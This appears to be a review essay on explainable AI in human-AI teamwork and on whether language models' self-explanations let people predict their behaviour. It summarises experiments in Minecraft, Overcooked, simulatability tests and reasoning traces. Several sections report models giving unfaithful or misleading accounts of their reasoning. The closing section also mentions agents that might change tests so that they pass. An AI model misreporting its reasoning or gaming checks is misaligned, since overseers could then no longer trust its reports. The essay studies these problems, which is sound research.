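Paleja and colleagues ran two experiments with the house-building game, one on what people understand and one on how fast they build. In the experiment on understanding, 48 people watched three episodes of play, each about ten minutes long, and could always see both players' screens. One episode had no explanation. Another had a status explanation, made up of short phrases such as "Human is Building" and "Chop Birch Wood". The remaining episode showed the partner's two decision trees, with the current path highlighted.

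Play stopped every two minutes so that people could answer questions on the three levels of situation awareness. Neither explanation improved their perception of the current situation, probably because the two screens already showed it. Both improved comprehension, such as knowing what the partner could do and what it took into account, and the trees helped more than the status phrases. Only the trees significantly improved projection, as one would expect, since a status phrase leaves out the conditions behind the partner's choice of job.

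These people had nothing to do except watch, so the experiment shows what the explanations can teach under favourable conditions.

### Building with the partner

The other experiment had 30 new participants, each with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. They built the house alone, then three times with the partner, in random order: once without explanations, once with status phrases and once with the trees. They believed they were working with three different agents, but the program was the same each time. The explanations covered the partner's choice of job, and half of the participants also saw explanations of its guess about what they were doing.

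The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues divided the participants into 13 slower "novices" and 17 faster "experts". Novices finished significantly faster with status phrases than with either the trees or no explanation. Viewers had learned most from the trees, but the trees gave novices no significant benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the explanations included the partner's guess about the expert than when the explanations covered only the partner's choice of job.

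Paleja and colleagues suspect that reading cost the experts more time than it saved. They had adjusted the partner to be cooperative, so experts may have known roughly what to expect from it anyway. A simple model shows how this could happen. Let q₀ be the chance that a person correctly anticipates the partner without an explanation, q₁ the chance with one, L the time lost through a wrong guess, and r the time spent reading. The explanation then saves, on average,

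(q₁ − q₀) · L − r

With made-up numbers and a wrong guess costing 10 seconds, the results could look like this:

| | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Reading time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, status phrase | 50% | 80% | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Novice, tree | 50% | 90% | 4 seconds | None |
| Expert, status phrase | 85% | 90% | 1 second | −0.5 seconds |
| Expert, tree | 85% | 95% | 4 seconds | −3 seconds |

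Predictions improve in every row, and the tree improves them most, but only the novice with the status phrase finishes sooner.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The groups were small, and the researchers decided to split people into novices and experts only after looking at the data. They did at least base the split on the houses people built alone, which the explanations could not have affected. The experts' slowdown was barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). Even the "novices" were not beginners, since everyone had to pass a tutorial and have those 20 hours of experience.

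Paleja and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness during the building. They assumed that each explanation would affect builders as it had affected viewers, but a busy builder may hardly have looked at the decision trees. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the experts understood the partner better but gained nothing from it, or never learned anything from the display.

The partner was also unusually easy to explain. The researchers wrote its rules by hand and tuned them in a pilot study with 30 people, and each of its trees had only four possible outcomes. A partner that had learned its behaviour might need a much larger tree or follow a less regular pattern.

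### Liking a partner that explains itself

Both novices and experts found the partner more intelligent, felt closer to it and reported a better working alliance when they could see its trees than when it gave no explanation. Trust rose significantly only among people who saw explanations of the partner's choice of job but no explanations of its guess about them. Experts thought better of a partner that explained itself even though the explanations slowed them down, which fits the view that explanations can impress people without helping them. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Maaike Harbers and colleagues that also found a better experience but no better performance.

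In one experiment, people rated an AI teammate that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent than one that explained more. Design sessions with participants suggested that what an AI teammate should explain, and when, depends on what the team needs to know at the time.

### Intentions that the agent announces and then drops

Fernandes and Sardinha wanted to know whether explanations would help people work with an agent that had learned its behaviour. In their Overcooked agent, a manager network picks one of 12 small jobs, such as fetching an onion or serving soup, and worker networks carry it out. The manager's choice is easy to put into words, and it is a faithful explanation because it directs the agent's movements. But the manager chooses again at every step of the game, ten times a second.

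In a pilot with eight students, a continuous stream of explanations was overwhelming. The researchers therefore limited explanations to useful moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent was about to add the last onion to a soup. They also left at least six seconds between messages. A typical message began "Now I'll" or "I'm going to".

The main experiment had 38 people, most of them experienced gamers, who played four rounds of 80 seconds. Some had no explanations, some saw text at the bottom of the screen, and some heard the same words in a computer voice:

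| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People who received either kind of explanation scored 114 on average, compared with 125 for those who received none, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The published figures imply a 95% interval from a loss of 25 points to a gain of about four. The researchers calculated that an effect had to be at least 0.86 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The observed difference was about 0.5 standard deviations, and an experiment of this size would detect a true effect that large only about 30% of the time. It is therefore unclear whether explanations did real harm or made no difference.

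The bond ratings are stronger evidence. People who heard the agent speak felt less of a bond with it than people who read the text or had no explanation, and the overall difference among the three groups remained significant after correcting for the 13 scales tested. One person who had played with the silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends." Speech did not raise workload compared with text.

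Fernandes and Sardinha hypothesize that people hear a spoken intention as a promise, which this agent often broke. Even if the manager switched jobs at only 2% of steps, an announced job would last three seconds (30 steps) only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). The silent agent would have dropped just as many jobs without anyone knowing. One person who read the text complained that, in the last two rounds, the agent repeatedly announced one job and then did another.

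The experiment did not test this hypothesis, but researchers could do so by giving the same voice to an agent that finishes what it announces and seeing whether the bond recovers. An unpleasant voice could also have lowered the ratings by itself, since the quality of the computer voice varied between people's browsers. Text may have done less damage only because it was easy to miss, as one reader noticed the messages only in the last round.

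The Minecraft experiment provides some indirect support. Its AI partner finishes each job before choosing another, so a phrase like "Chop Birch Wood" stays true until the wood is chopped. People felt closer to the partner when they could see these phrases. But the two experiments also differed in the game, the agent and how the explanations were delivered.

### Showing the agent's next few moves

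Many agents trained by trial and error output only their next movement, so they have no intentions to show a teammate. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a separate model to predict the agent's actions. The model learned from records of the agent playing Overcooked with other programs and needed no access to the agent's inner workings. During the game, it predicted the agent's next three actions, which appeared as arrows and icons on the map.

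The researchers assigned 87 people to play with these predictions, with random predictions, or with none. Everyone played in five kitchens with two agents, one trained only with copies of itself and the other with a variety of partners. Accurate predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. In the other kitchen, most teams divided the work so that the players' paths rarely crossed, which left little to coordinate.

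Random predictions did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the predictions. In the fake-review experiment, by contrast, random highlights had produced most of the improvement. The predictions didn't have to be perfect to help. With human partners, the model predicted between 60% and 87% of individual actions correctly, depending on the agent and the kitchen.

These results are better than those for spoken and written intentions, and the design of the display may explain why. At five steps a second, three actions cover 0.6 seconds, which gives the agent little time to do something else. The arrows were also on the map, where people were already looking, and showed which way the agent was about to go, which mattered in a narrow kitchen. In one example, one agent took the upper route to the serving counter and the other took the lower one, even with the person in its way, which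 a player could hardly have known in advance.

The arrows give no reasons, however, and the experiment does not show that people learned how the agents behave. Wang and colleagues did not test people with the arrows turned off, and they measured awareness by asking people how well they could predict the agent's intentions. The answers reflect perceived understanding, and the players may have meant only that they could read the arrows.

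### Explaining between rounds

If the main problem is attention, showing the explanation between rounds should avoid it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. Fifty people played four rounds in each of two Overcooked kitchens. After every round, one group saw the decision tree that controlled their partner, while another group played with the same partner but never saw the tree. Seeing it did not raise scores in either kitchen.

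Distraction can't explain this result, because nobody had to read while playing. People may have had little to learn from the trees. After the researchers removed redundant branches, one tree had two possible outcomes and the other had three, so people could have learned much the same from watching. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

Another group could edit the tree as well as see it. They had no time limit and could expand the tree to as many as 16 outcomes. In the larger kitchen, where the players could choose whether to cooperate, this group scored higher than people who only saw the tree or never saw it. But they may have done better because they had improved the partner rather than because they understood it better. Across the whole experiment, people who were already familiar with decision trees improved faster in that kitchen.

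Another ten people played with a neural network that offered no explanation. It was a stronger player from the start, and its teams scored significantly higher than every other group in the smaller kitchen. In the larger kitchen, only the people who edited their partner's tree came close to its teams' scores. If a designer makes an agent less capable so that people can understand it, the explanations therefore need to improve the team's performance by at least as much as the weaker agent reduces it.

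### Letting people answer back

Several of Fernandes and Sardinha's participants wanted to talk with the agent. One said that it reported what it was doing but would not take instructions, so they could not really coordinate. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent that could exchange messages with its human partner. Sixty-eight people made burgers with an agent run by GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI. Depending on the group, both partners could send messages, only one could, or neither could.

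Teams performed worst when messages went both ways. People tended to overlook messages because sending and receiving them got in the way of cooking, and they relied more on what the agent did than on what it wrote. Some versions of the agent inferred the person's intentions and adapted to them. This did not significantly improve team performance, but people felt they understood the agent better and that it understood them.

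The result is a reason for caution about adding conversation to fast work. However, players would lose less time if they could say "I've got the onions" without letting go of the controls, and a faster model could reply sooner.

### The trade-off between understanding and workload

A shorter explanation is easier to take in but usually teaches less. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe this trade-off mathematically. The information bottleneck is a method of compressing data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. Let X be the details of a situation, Y what the person needs to predict, and Z an explanation that sorts situations into groups. The best explanation maximises

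I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

I(Y; Z) is the number of bits the explanation carries about Y, called its informativeness. I(X; Z) is the number of bits it carries about the situation, called its complexity. A larger β penalizes complexity more heavily, so a designer would choose a larger β, and hence a coarser explanation, for someone with less attention to spare.

In practice, Sanneman and colleagues replaced informativeness with the average squared error a person would make when predicting from the explanation, because some wrong predictions are worse than others. Suppose an agent values four equally common locations at 0, 1, 8 and 9 points. An explanation can group some of them together and give only the average for each group:

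| Explanation | Complexity | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One average for all four | 0 bits | 16.25 |
| 0 with 8, and 1 with 9 | 1 bit | 16 |
| 0 with 1, and 8 with 9 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| All four values | 2 bits | 0 |

One well-chosen bit of information removes nearly all the error, and a second adds very little. Readers learn almost nothing from a badly chosen bit, though it takes just as much effort to read. The usefulness of an explanation therefore depends on what it groups together as well as on its length.

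Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match what people experience. They used answers from 45 people in a survey about moving around a grid and 45 in one about collecting coloured samples. Maps with one to eight regions showed roughly how much reward an agent would get for each location or colour. People ranked the features by value, planned the best path and rated their workload.

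People ranked the features less accurately when the maps had more error, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.97. Complexity was less strongly linked to workload. That link was significant in only one of the four separate comparisons (0.53, against 0.18 to 0.24 in the others), but in every survey when the researchers combined the two tasks. Error in the maps predicted how well people planned paths on the grid, but not how well they planned them with the colours. The grid maps were in the same place as the task, whereas people had to carry what they had learned about colours from one chart to another.

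A designer could use this approach to set an acceptable workload and then find the most informative explanation within that limit. A builder halfway up a wall would have a much lower limit than one resting between games. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the limit continuously from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, but the idea has not been tested.

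The surveys had no time limit and no partner, so they provide little direct evidence about live teamwork. The formula also has no term for when an explanation arrives, how long it stays true or where it appears on the screen. A tree with four outcomes carries at most two bits of information about the situation, which counts as simple, yet the Minecraft novices showed no measurable benefit from trees of that size. The approach seems more useful for choosing between explanations in the same format than for deciding whether to interrupt someone.

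### Timing, length and commitment

During a task, the best-supported explanation is a brief indication of what the agent is doing or about to do. It should arrive while the person can still react and appear where they are already looking. Reasons and rules take longer to absorb, so saving them for breaks makes sense, but the one experiment that did so found no benefit. A short status phrase would be a sensible default for novices. Experts should be able to turn it off, since limited evidence suggests it may slow them down.

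Designers also have to decide how firmly the agent should stick to its announced plans. An agent that always finishes an announced job is easier to plan around, but it will sometimes fetch an onion that nobody needs any more. As a compromise, it could change jobs only when the benefit is large, and announce the change with a message such as "Leaving the onions to you." It could also announce only what it will do in the next second or so, as Wang and colleagues' display did. No experiment has compared these options.

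### Whether experts gain over longer periods

An explanation that slows experts down at first could still help them later. Fernandes and Sardinha's participants played for only a little over five minutes in total, and those with explanations seemed to improve faster, by 9.3 points a round against 4.6 (p = 0.087). If the scores of 114 and 125 are averages over the four rounds played, these rates imply that people with explanations started about 18 points behind and finished about four behind. Had those rates continued, they would have caught up by a fifth round and needed about nine rounds to make up all the points they had lost.

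This projection assumes that both groups would keep improving at the same rate, which is unlikely, and the difference in rates may be due to chance. It does show that four rounds are too few to settle the matter. A better study would define an expert in advance, by a score on a solo test, and have experts work with the same agent for perhaps 20 rounds over several days. The agent's behaviour should be complicated enough that people can't learn it all by watching a few rounds. The experts would be assigned at random to one of four groups:

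- no explanation
- short status phrases during play
- the agent's rule, shown between rounds
- irrelevant phrases during play, as frequent and as long as the status phrases

The irrelevant phrases would show how much of any slowdown comes from distraction alone. Nobody would get explanations in the last five rounds. Besides the score, researchers could record how often the partners block each other or start the same job, a measure that Gyevnar and Towers recommend for teams. Researchers should test predictions in separate rounds.

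If explanations give experts a better mental model, experts who had them should overtake the group without explanations and stay ahead in the last five rounds. If explanations only distract, experts who saw phrases during play should lag behind until the phrases disappear, whether or not the phrases were relevant. Experts might also learn to ignore the display, and so catch up but never get ahead. If scores vary as much as Fernandes and Sardinha's, the study would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference between any two groups.

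## Do language models' accounts of themselves help people predict them?

A method like LIME bases its explanations on tests of a model's behaviour. A language model can write its own explanation in fluent prose, but that explanation may not match what led to its answer.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's account of its reasoning would not have helped people predict its behavior. A user gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, a list of 14 television shows and asked for a short story about any two of them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 of its responses, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses. Anyone who believed the stated reason would have expected the order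 to make no difference.

Popularity is a sensible reason for choosing a cartoon, so a reader has little cause to doubt an explanation that cites it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities of an explanation. Language models are good at giving plausible explanations, so experiments have to test whether those explanations are also faithful and useful.

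### Reasoning traces, summaries and later explanations

Users of language models may see several kinds of explanation:

- A reasoning trace is text that a model writes before it answers, as it works through the problem.
- A summary is a shorter version of the trace. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the full traces.
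- A post-hoc explanation is a case for the answer, written after the model has given it.

A reasoning trace can influence a model's answer because the model writes the trace first. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the traces of three models and comparing 30,000 of the resulting answers with 15,000 ordinary ones. As the title indicates, the traces affected the answers, but the models did not acknowledge it.

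Even a trace that shapes the answer can leave out something important. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked for an alternative history in which the US president Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, but 27 of the 30 traces did not discuss how to portray him. When the researchers replaced his name with an invented one, only three of 30 responses made the character peace-seeking. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request, and a reader could not have predicted this from the traces.

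Readers can also misread what a reasoning trace does contain. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports that people misunderstand how a model's reasoning unfolded.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

An explanation can be incomplete and still help someone predict the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read a short description of a case, chose between two options and explained its choice. Most of the cases came from standard datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave a company. Others were moral dilemmas about who a car should hit.

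The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. Suppose a model decides that one patient has heart disease but that another, who differs only in age, does not. Age must have mattered, so a faithful explanation of the first decision should include it. An observer who read that explanation would have a better chance of predicting the second decision.

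The observers in this counterfactual simulation were five other language models rather than people. For each of 7,000 pairs of cases, they predicted the decision on the second case twice, first from the original decision alone and then from the decision and its explanation.

Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the gain is (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.27, so the explanations removed about 27% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse. Dividing by the room for improvement makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty, but it can also make a modest change look large. For example, an eight-point rise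 from 90% would be a gain of 0.8.

All 18 models' explanations helped the observers. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. They varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Among the smaller models, explanations tended to improve with model size, but the leading commercial models showed no such trend.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

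### Explanations that misled every observer

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 7% for the leading ones.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and hit the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way. The stated principle was clear and easy to apply, but anyone who used it to predict the second choice would have been wrong.

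Most of the misleading explanations don't look like attempts to hide a bias. In the income task, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts. An operator can be misled either way, but training might improve a model that explains itself badly, whereas it might teach a model with a reason to conceal something to conceal it better. Mayne and colleagues tested only settings where the models had no obvious reason to conceal anything.

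### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

A good explanation of a medical decision might help an observer whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. They did this for the three strongest models in each family:

| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's |
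|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations helped observers more than other models' explanations did in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The observers probably learned mostly how a language model tends to weigh such facts, which another model could describe nearly as well.

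This makes little difference to someone who only wants a good prediction. It matters more when a model behaves unlike others, because another model's explanation is then a poor guide and the operator has to rely on whatever self-knowledge the model has.

### When people made the predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as models. Their 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. Each volunteer saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no general-knowledge question and predicted its answer to a related one. In a second phase, they also saw either GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning or an explanation it gave after answering.

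| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The volunteers would have scored about 50% by guessing. They became much more confident but hardly more accurate. The published table implies about 700 predictions in each phase. If these were independent, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would be from a loss of about three points to a gain of seven. Practice could also explain a two-point gain, because the phase with explanations came second. The experiment therefore can't show that the explanations helped people, although it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

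The volunteers' notes suggest why the explanations helped with some questions and not others. People did well when an explanation gave a criterion that also applied to the new question, and struggled when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not covered. Some relied on an irrelevant detail. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth use this note to illustrate how a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

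As in Mayne and colleagues' car example, readers of a local explanation had to guess how far its reasoning extended.

### Why model observers may not stand in for people

Explanations seemed to help Hong and Roth's model observers far more than they helped the people. GPT-3.5, the weaker of the two models, became about 30 percentage points more accurate on average, and GPT-4.1, the stronger, about 15. However, the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose.

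In one set of results, GPT-3.5's overall accuracy on one type of question rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. About nine tenths of this apparent benefit came from guessing more often. GPT-3.5 guessed on 91.4% of the questions, up from 56.6%, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had guessed more often without guessing any better, its overall accuracy would still have reached 77% (0.914 × 0.843).

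The model observer also matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time on questions both had answered. With two possible answers, random guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) identify a further problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They had language models predict the output of text classifiers, such as whether a film review would be labelled positive. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% without any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To score 70%, a model must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches all of its right answers.

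The models could apparently do this by solving the task themselves and making some of the same errors. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. People are less likely to share a classifier's mistakes, so explanations could help them more than such a test suggests.

Hiding the category names kept the models from simply solving the task, but it created a different problem. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only revealed which hidden label stood for which category. It beat every genuine concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. A test with model observers can therefore either understate or overstate how useful an explanation is.

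These results come from fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger observers might use explanations better. Mayne and colleagues also avoid part of the problem by subtracting the observers' accuracy without explanations. But they still measure the gain for a reader that never gets tired, checks every sentence and may already work much like the model it is predicting. Hong and Roth's results with volunteers suggest that people may gain much less.

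The choice of task also affects which explanations look best. In its first set of experiments, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that step-by-step reasoning and post-hoc explanations helped model observers about equally. In a later experiment on reading comprehension, reasoning raised an observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by three to four. Much of the benefit seems to have come from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, since one model's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting that model and by 18.2 points on average when predicting the others.

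In the same experiment, a plain sentence naming the part of the passage that had most influenced the answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote such findings in smoother prose, the gain fell to about two points. No people took part, so human readers might still find the smoother version easier to use.

### Training models to explain themselves

Decisions about diabetes or income follow fairly regular patterns, but operators may need explanations most when a model does something strange. To study such behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one language model reads another's responses to real users and flags anything unexpected. The first model then investigates the cause by editing the prompt in various ways, collecting new responses and recording how often the behaviour recurs.

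In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that generated random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code had parameters called "max" and "min", but it could return numbers higher than "max". When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

Such experiments are a demanding test of self-explanations. An observer reads the conversation and the model's explanation of its behaviour, then predicts whether a given edit would change that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used five observer models of different strengths. The ordinary self-explanations of two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, did not help any of the observers.

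The researchers then trained each of these models on more than 20,000 explanations produced by the investigations. After training, the models' explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The stronger observers could already predict well from the conversation alone. The new explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and these observers were capable enough to draw the wrong conclusions from them.

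Another test shows how training can change the style of an explanation without making it more informative. A user asked each model whether someone in a personal dispute had behaved badly, and added an opinion of their own. The researchers had checked whether this opinion changed the model's verdict, and then asked the model to explain itself:

| | Blamed the opinion when it had mattered | Blamed it when it had not |
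|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% | 31% |

Before training, neither model's explanations gave any sign that the user's opinion had influenced its answer. After training, the smaller model's explanations sounded much more candid, but they cited the opinion almost as often when it had made no difference as when it had. The larger model's explanations were somewhat informative, because they cited the opinion twice as often when it had affected the answer as when it had not.

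Training worked better when the question was narrower. Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. On new cases, both models then did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversations. This suggests an operator might learn more by asking a suitably trained model "Would you still have done this if the parameters had different names?" than by asking "Why did you do it?" But the operator has to think of the right question, and nobody has tested the approach with people.

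The researchers found no sign that this skill depended on self-knowledge. When they trained two models on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, but they used models without such training and simpler tasks. In both studies, an outside model could provide most of the benefit of a model's own predictions or explanations.

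Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may also explain why self-explanations helped observers in Mayne and colleagues' study but not in their own. If so, self-explanations help most with routine decisions, which an operator may soon learn to predict from experience anyway, and least with surprising ones.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Operators also use self-explanations to decide whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this on high school graduates, using hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

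The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust |
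|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepted answers at random would score 50%, because half of the answers were wrong.

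Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust by persuading people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this only in part. The group that saw no explanation had the highest rate of false trust, 47.3%. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in every group had limited knowledge. One-sided explanations were associated with more acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Traces improved participants' judgments, raising acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones.

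Two-sided explanations had the best balance. People who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Summaries had the same two effects, but both were smaller. The evidence is thin because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The apparent benefit on wrong answers was seven points, while the margin of error for a difference between two groups is around 14 points.

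The case against an answer may also be weak. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the case against it mostly listed mistakes someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong. Such objections could make people doubt answers they would otherwise have judged correctly. When people said they already knew how to solve the problem, they judged the answer correctly 61.5% of the time with two-sided explanations and 80.0% of the time with no explanation, though these subgroups were small.

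People's ratings were again a poor guide. In 83.0% of cases, they said that a one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations without seeing R1's reasoning, so they could have matched how R1 reached its answer only by coincidence.

The less popular traces may have helped partly because some of them were hard to follow. When people found a trace unhelpful, they usually rejected the answer, and their judgments were correct 66.7% of the time. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and their judgments were correct only 55.8% of the time. Messy reasoning may be a sign that an answer is less reliable. A summary could hide that sign, and people's judgments were only slightly more accurate when they found a summary unhelpful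 (58.3%) than when they found it helpful (57.0%).

None of this shows whether people could predict DeepSeek R1's answer to another question. To help with prediction, a two-sided explanation would have to cover what could have led the model to a different answer, as well as why its answer might be wrong.

### Agents that work on long tasks

These experiments concern single responses. Many language models now work as agents that take a long series of actions, and a person who supervises one may need to know hours in advance whether it will delete a file, spend money or ask for help. No experiment described here tests whether an agent's account of itself helps people predict such actions.

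People who can predict a model's single answers may not be able to predict a series of decisions. If a person predicts each of an agent's decisions with 90% accuracy and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 20 in a row correctly is about 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). In practice, the errors would not be independent, because an early decision changes the later choices. A supervisor may not need to predict every step but does need to know which steps matter. An explanation of the current step may not show that.

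*From Control to Foresight* (2026) describes how a person supervising an agent typically has to approve or correct a single proposed sequence of actions. The agent may have explored many alternatives and their consequences, but the person can't see these and has to imagine them. For example, one delayed flight can lead to several missed connections. The paper proposes simulating possible futures to show people where a choice might lead. This might help them more than a better account of the agent's reasons, since working out the consequences is often the hard part.

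In a useful first experiment, researchers could stop a coding agent halfway through a long job and ask people to predict what it will do next, such as whether it will change the tests to make them pass, or whether it will work around a failed tool or stop and report the problem. One group would see only the log of the agent's actions. A second would also see the agent's own account of its plans and reasons, and a third would see an account that a different model wrote from the same log. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the agent's account contains anything that an outside model could not have inferred.

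The researchers could restart the agent 30 times from the same point, as Karvonen and colleagues did with single responses, and count how often it takes each action. People would give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, so that a well-informed person would not look ignorant just because the agent is unpredictable. Some of the restarts should include a change, such as a new instruction or a missing file, because a person who has read the agent's plan can predict much of what it does just by assuming that it will follow the plan.
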